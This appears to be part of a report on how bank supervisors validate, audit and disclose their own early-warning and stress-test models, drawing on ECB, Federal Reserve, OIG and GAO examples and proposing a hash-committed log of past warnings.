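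| Rejected alternatives | 57 of 60 candidate features, with a reason for each; a random forest that scored about the same |
| Test design | Expanding window from 2012 to 2024, with an alarm threshold of 4.8% set from costs |
| Scores with intervals | Hit rate 80% (58% to 92%), false-alarm rate 10% (8% to 12%) |
| Explanation tests | Shapley values with a fixed baseline, recalculated with five random seeds |
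| Known limits | No past case of a run by uninsured depositors |
| Approval | Names of the validator and the committee, their conditions, and an expiry date |
| Change log | Each change since approval, with its date, reason and effect on the scores |
| Monitoring triggers | Review after two missed cases in a row, or if the model flags more than 15% of banks |

Documenting a model's permitted uses matters because people find new uses for a score once it exists. The Federal Reserve warns in SR 26-2, its guidance for banks, that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk. Supervisors could similarly use an inspection ranking when discussing whether a bank may pay dividends, although nobody tested it for that purpose.

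A trigger that depends on missed cases works slowly. A model whose hit rate is still 80% will miss the next two distressed banks 4% of the time. If the hit rate has fallen to 40%, the model will miss both only 36% of the time, and years may pass before two banks become distressed. The file therefore also needs triggers that staff can check every quarter, such as a jump in the share of banks flagged.

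### Reproducing one score

Kouris, Arranz Barquero and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting bank's distress using AI and NLP on financial news*, describe Cassandra, a proof of concept built by ECB staff. It scores the tone of news headlines and uses the scores to predict whether a bank will enter distress within two months. Its version based on XGBoost, the boosted-tree program, had a hit rate of 85.7% on data from 2019 to 2023. With a complete file, a reviewer could check that figure in six steps:

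1. Retrieve the stored data and confirm that nobody has changed them since the test.
2. Rebuild the test set and count its rows. There should be 4,958 bank-months, seven of them followed by distress.
3. Load the frozen model and its alarm threshold, and run it on those rows.
4. Count the alarms. The model should flag 6 of the 7 distress cases and 487 of the 4,951 calm ones.
5. Calculate the rates: 6/7 is 85.7% and 487/4,951 is 9.8%.
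6. Check that the other published scores are consistent with these.

Kouris and colleagues published the counts, so anyone can do the last two steps. The hit rate and false-alarm rate are correct, but another score does not fit. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the hit rate *h* and the false-alarm rate *f* at any threshold *t*:

$$KS=\max_t\,\big[h(t)-f(t)\big]$$

At the threshold used, the gap is 75.9 percentage points, so the statistic must be at least that high, but the reported value is 69.2. For the random forest, the gap is 66.3 points and the reported value is 45.8. The two sets of scores therefore cannot come from the same forecasts. Perhaps someone reran the models and updated only one table. With a change log, readers could trace each figure to its run.

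The number of distress events also varies, from 94 in the slides to 76 in the paper's text and 65 in its table of training and test data. Some of the drop is because the team left out banks with little news coverage. The slides describe the hit rate of about 85% as "accuracy", but the model's accuracy (the share of all forecasts that were right) was 90%. A model that never flagged a bank would have an accuracy of 99.9%.

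With seven distress cases, the 95% interval for the hit rate runs from 49% to 97%. About one in 82 alarms was correct. Logistic regression flagged three of the seven cases, with 324 false alarms, and the difference in hit rate could easily be due to chance.

The test may also contain a leak that rerunning the code would not reveal. Some of the tone scores come from Llama 2 and Mistral, language models whose training data probably cover much of the test period, so the scores may reflect hindsight. The file should list this as a known limitation.

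### Who can check a supervisor's model

A separate validation unit is best placed to do this work, because its staff can access the confidential data and run the code. But the managers whose models the unit criticises may control its budget and promotions. At the Federal Reserve in 2015, the people who built the stress-test models and those who validated them worked in different groups but reported to the same director.

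Internal auditors check whether the validators are doing their job. The Federal Reserve writes that a bank's internal auditors should generally assess whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff follow its policies, rather than repeat the validation. Bains and colleagues recommend a similar division for supervisors' own AI, with controls within the business team, a risk management function and an independent audit.

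Some auditors are independent of the managers of the institutions they audit and publish their findings. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General investigates the organisation from within and reports to Congress. The Government Accountability Office audits federal agencies on behalf of Congress. In the euro area, the European Court of Auditors can examine how efficiently the ECB is managed, including its banking supervision. These auditors mostly read documents and interview staff, so they are more likely to discover that nobody tested a model than that it produces wrong results.

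Academics can do the technical work if they get the data. The Federal Reserve has a council of outside academics, but it advises on the validation programme as a whole. Some academics get confidential data. *Approaching European Supervisory Risk Assessment with SupTech* (2022), by researchers at a Lisbon university, models supervisors' risk scores using real supervisory data on Portuguese banks.

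Finding enough qualified reviewers is hard even for a large authority. One reviewer told the OIG that very few people in the Federal Reserve System could validate one particular model, and one of them was about to retire. An authority with two data scientists can hardly have one team build a model and another check it, but it could exchange reviewers with another central bank.

### The inspector general's audit

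The Federal Reserve OIG, in *The Board Identified Areas of Improvement for Its Supervisory Stress Testing Model* (2015), compared the Fed's validation of its own stress-test models with the 2011 guidance for banks. The Fed's director of supervision expected the Fed's own procedures to comply with that guidance too. The auditors reviewed validation reports for about 16% of the main models, emphasizing the riskier ones, and interviewed ten reviewers.

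About 85 employees validated the Fed's models over about two months, alongside their normal jobs. Developers sometimes changed a model afterwards. Several reviewers could not check these changes before the Fed used the model, and some did not know about them. The validation unit had found a much higher risk of error in models that changed substantially at this stage.

Nine of the ten reviewers described some obstacle to their work, such as too little time or documentation that was hard to get or understand, but only three mentioned any obstacle in their reports. One team did not validate a model bought from a vendor, reasoning that it was widely used and therefore trusted, and did not record that decision. A senior manager who read only the reports would have had too much confidence in the models.

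The model inventory also did not clearly show each model's purpose, when it was last updated or when it had been validated. The developers and validators disagreed about who had been responsible for maintaining the inventory.

The Fed's own validation unit made the harshest criticism, concluding in December 2014 that some governance practices had "fundamental weaknesses in key areas". The unit noted that when the Fed found similar problems at a bank, it typically told the bank to fix them, in some cases immediately.

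The Fed had already decided to replace most of the part-time reviewers with permanent staff, led from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. It generally agreed with the OIG's eight recommendations and had addressed one by the time the audit came out, by adding a section to the validation report template that covers obstacles. The OIG considered the plans for the other seven adequate and intended to check them later.

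A similar new audit would apply a less precise standard. The 2011 guidance listed what an inventory should contain, so the auditors could point to missing items. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve refers only to "sufficient information to understand model risks". A manager could argue that an inventory without validation dates meets that description.

### The Government Accountability Office's audit

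A year later, GAO's *Additional Actions Could Help Ensure the Achievement of Stress Test Goals* (2016) examined the stress-test models as a system. Separate models project different kinds of loss and income, and the Fed combines their results to get each bank's capital ratio. GAO found that the Fed had not measured how uncertain the final ratio was, or how much it depended on modelling choices, even though the Fed treated both as important in its own guidance for banks.

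Validating each model separately cannot answer this, because the total uncertainty depends on whether the models' errors move together. If model *i* has a standard error *σ*ᵢ and the errors of models *i* and *j* have a correlation *ρ*ᵢⱼ, then

$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2=\sum_i\sigma_i^2+2\sum_{i<j}\rho_{ij}\,\sigma_i\,\sigma_j$$

Suppose five models each have a standard error of 0.4 percentage points of the capital ratio. The total standard error is 0.9 points if their errors are independent and 1.5 points if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5. A positive correlation is likely, because the models share a scenario and many use data from the same recession.

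Some people expected more from the audit. American Banker's *GAO All But Endorses Fed Stress Tests, Dashing Industry Hopes* quotes a consultant at PwC who called the recommendations "really tweaks". The five that concerned model risk nevertheless took the Fed more than seven years to complete:

| GAO's recommendation | What the Fed did |
|---|---|
| Apply its modelling principles to the combined system | Revised its principles and policies from 2017 |
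| Document how the models interact | Finished the documents in 2019 |
| Test the uncertainty and sensitivity of the final capital ratios | Had a process largely in place by January 2021 |
| Tell the board about the uncertainty | Finalised procedures in March 2024 |
| Have the board and senior staff decide how much uncertainty is tolerable | Finalised procedures in March 2024 |

In March 2020, GAO reminded the Fed in *Federal Reserve Recommendations* (2020) that the last two recommendations were still open. The stress test began to set each large bank's capital buffer that year. For about four years, the Fed therefore imposed buffers based on the models without final procedures for telling its board how uncertain the results were.

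GAO now lists all five recommendations as implemented. Its notes confirm that the Fed has procedures for measuring the uncertainty but give no figures, so the public does not know how large it is.

Auditors appear to have paid less attention to newer tools. The Federal Reserve OIG's *2025–2026 Major Management Challenges for the Board* (2025) includes the Fed's own use of AI, but the highlights of the OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), which covers April to September, mention no audit of a supervisory model.

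### What the public can find out

The table compares the public evidence for five sets of supervisors' own models with the evidence a reader would expect from guidance. "None known" means that no public evidence has been found, though the authority may still have done the work.

| | ECB, small-bank warning tree | ECB, Cassandra | Federal Reserve, community-bank risk tiers | Federal Reserve, stress-test models | Bank of England, crisis models |
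|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In wide use | Proof of concept | Deployed in 2023 | In use | Research; link to tools in use unclear |
| Out-of-time score | Hit rate of 79%, no false-alarm rate | Hit rate of 86%, false-alarm rate of 10% | None known | None known | AUROC of 0.87 |
| Simple benchmark | Logistic regression, on a random split | Logistic regression | None known | Only a comparison of old and new models | Logistic regression |
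| Distress events | About 350 | 65, of which 7 in the test | None known | Does not apply | 49 crises |
| Reasons for features | Yes | Partly | Data sources only | Equations and variables | Yes |
| Explanation test | Readable tree without its cut-offs | Shapley values, no stability test known | None known | Readable equations | Shapley values |
| Independent review | None known | None known | None known | OIG and GAO | Replication files for outsiders |
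| Results since launch | Possibly the 79% | Not launched | None known | None known | None known |

There is more public evidence about research models than about most of the tools supervisors use, because researchers have to report their tests to get published. But a research model's good score is weak evidence of how well a tool in use performs, since that tool may have different features or data.

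*A new approach to Early Warning Systems for small European banks* (Bräuning, Malikkidou and colleagues, 2019) describes the ECB's early-warning decision tree as a widely used tool for overseeing about 3,000 smaller banks that national authorities supervise directly. The directorate responsible for that oversight built the tool, according to *A new approach to Early Warning Systems* (Malikkidou and Brauning, 2024). The developers followed a standard method for data projects, which has six phases, from understanding the task to deployment, but no phase for independent review.

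Bräuning and colleagues explain their choice of features in unusual detail. They started with more than 3,000 variables and removed those with many missing values, almost no variation or a correlation above 0.9 with another variable. They then kept the 100 that best predicted distress individually, and used boosting and expert judgement to reduce these to 12. The decision tree first splits banks by whether they are making a profit, then splits the profitable ones by their bad loans.

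On a random quarter of the data, the decision tree had a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 3%, compared with 81% and 2% for logistic regression. Readers need both the text and the table to work out these figures, because the table swaps the labels for the two kinds of error. Anyone who applied the text's definitions to the table would think the tree missed only 3% of distressed banks, when it missed 10%.

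The random split probably makes the scores too high, because a bank that enters distress stays in the data in later quarters and can appear in both the training and the test data. Part of the task is therefore to recognise banks that are already in distress. The most useful benchmark would be a rule that predicts each bank will keep its status from the previous quarter. If that rule did nearly as well, the tree would add little early warning.

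It is also unclear how many of the tree's alarms are right. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between predictions and outcomes beyond chance, was 0.80 in the test. Given the two error rates, this value implies that about a tenth of the test rows were distress cases and that 77% of alarms were right. But 350 cases among 3,000 banks over six quarters would be only 2% of the rows, and then 38% of alarms would be right. Data cleaning may have removed many rows without distress, but a supervisor who uses the tree for all 3,000 banks needs to know which figure applies.

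The team built the tree on data from late 2014 to early 2016 and found in an out-of-time test that it identified 79% of distress cases in 2017. This figure is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, since flagging every bank would identify 100%. Most of the missed cases involved problems such as poor governance, which the tree's features do not measure.

Much less information is available about the Federal Reserve's tool. Its AI inventory describes a model, deployed on 30 October 2023, that sorts community banks into risk tiers and helps determine how intensively examiners review them. The entry lists the data sources but gives no test results. The field for the model's output reads, "Statistical methods are used in the variable selection process for a model". A related model, which sorts banks into high, moderate and low risk, has been in a pilot since October 2019.

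The risk-management section of the Federal Reserve's AI inventory is empty because the Fed classified none of its uses of AI as high-impact. The classification concerns people's rights and safety, so a model can influence how closely examiners inspect a bank without being classified as high-impact. The Fed's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) also provides for regular audits in connection with high-impact AI, but they check privacy rather than accuracy.

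### Not published or not done

When evidence is not public, outsiders rely mainly on official audits to tell whether it exists. The Fed does not publish its validation reports on the stress-test models, but the OIG has read a sample of them, so the validation took place. However, reviewers chose to trust the vendor model and did not validate it. GAO found that before its 2016 audit the Fed had no analysis of the whole system's uncertainty to publish.

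No such audit is known for the community-bank tiers. The Fed's experienced validation staff may have tested the model thoroughly, or may have concentrated on the stress tests, where more money is at stake. An authority could settle the question without releasing any results by publishing when the model was last validated, who validated it and how many serious findings remain open.

### Reasons for secrecy

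Confidentiality is a strong reason not to publish data on individual banks. Supervisory returns contain business secrets, and banks may be less open with examiners if they expect their answers to become public. An aggregate figure, such as a hit rate of 16 out of 20, doesn't expose any one bank unless the group is small. If an authority reports that it missed one distressed bank in a country where only one got into trouble that year, readers will know which bank it was. Cassandra's headlines come from public sources, so confidentiality is hardly a reason to withhold its data.

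Publishing current alarms could also cause the distress that the model predicts, because depositors may run from a bank on the list. Stress tests show that bad news does not always have this effect. In May 2009, during the financial crisis, the Fed announced that ten of the 19 largest American banking groups did not have enough capital for its adverse scenario and initially had to add a combined $185 billion. A senior official quoted by the Federal Reserve OIG believed that the credibility of the exercise and the publication of its results helped stabilise the system. However, those banks had to submit plans for raising the capital, whereas an early-warning alarm comes with no remedy. An authority therefore has good reason to keep current alarms secret, but publishing the total number of alarms over several past years carries much less risk.

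Authorities can also point out that staff use a model's output only as advice. Bräuning and colleagues insist that the ECB's decision tree helps set priorities and should never trigger supervisory action. This lowers the stakes for a flagged bank, since an analyst will look at the evidence before anyone acts. It gives less protection against the model missing a troubled bank, because staff may never examine that bank. An authority that relies on this argument should be able to show how often its analysts disagree with the model and who turns out to be right. If the model has little influence, publishing its overall accuracy should do little harm.

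A better reason for withholding the decision tree's cut-offs is that banks could game them, which is the issue in the dispute over the Fed's stress tests. This does not justify withholding test scores, because nobody can work out a cut-off from a hit rate.

Secrecy also protects a model only if the authority can keep the secret. The Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Needs a More Robust Insider Risk Management Program* (July 2026) found that the Fed did not effectively identify and manage insider threats to its information. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that insiders had compromised several kinds of sensitive information, including some about bank stress tests. This is mainly an argument for better security, but it also gives some support to publication, because a leak gives whoever obtains the information an advantage over everyone else.

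### What authorities could release safely

An authority could publish how many banks its model flagged, how many later got into distress, and how many were in both groups. It could add the same figures for a simple benchmark. For the Fed's community-bank tiers, a table could show how many banks in each tier had their ratings cut within two years. The authority could combine several years, or several countries, until no group is small enough to identify a bank.

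The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation has long published the number of American banks on its list of problem banks without naming them. It has also published their total assets. A sudden jump in total assets suggests that a large bank has joined the list, so counts are safer to publish than total assets when reporting on an early-warning model.

A delayed log of warnings would be even more useful, because it would be free of hindsight. The authority should not release only the warnings about banks that later failed. Such a list would show the hits and leave out the false alarms. Readers also need some assurance that nobody edited the log afterwards, which the authority can provide without revealing its contents:

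1. Each quarter, it saves its forecasts for all banks in a file, with the model version, the threshold and a long random number.
2. It calculates the file's hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character, and publishes the code.
3. After several years, it gives the file to an outside auditor, who recalculates the hash and compares it with the published one.
4. The auditor scores the forecasts and publishes the totals.

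The random number stops outsiders from working out the forecasts by checking guesses against the code. The authority should publish only one code per model each quarter, because otherwise it could prepare several sets of forecasts and later reveal the best. The auditor also needs a record of what supervisors did after each alarm, to account for banks they rescued.
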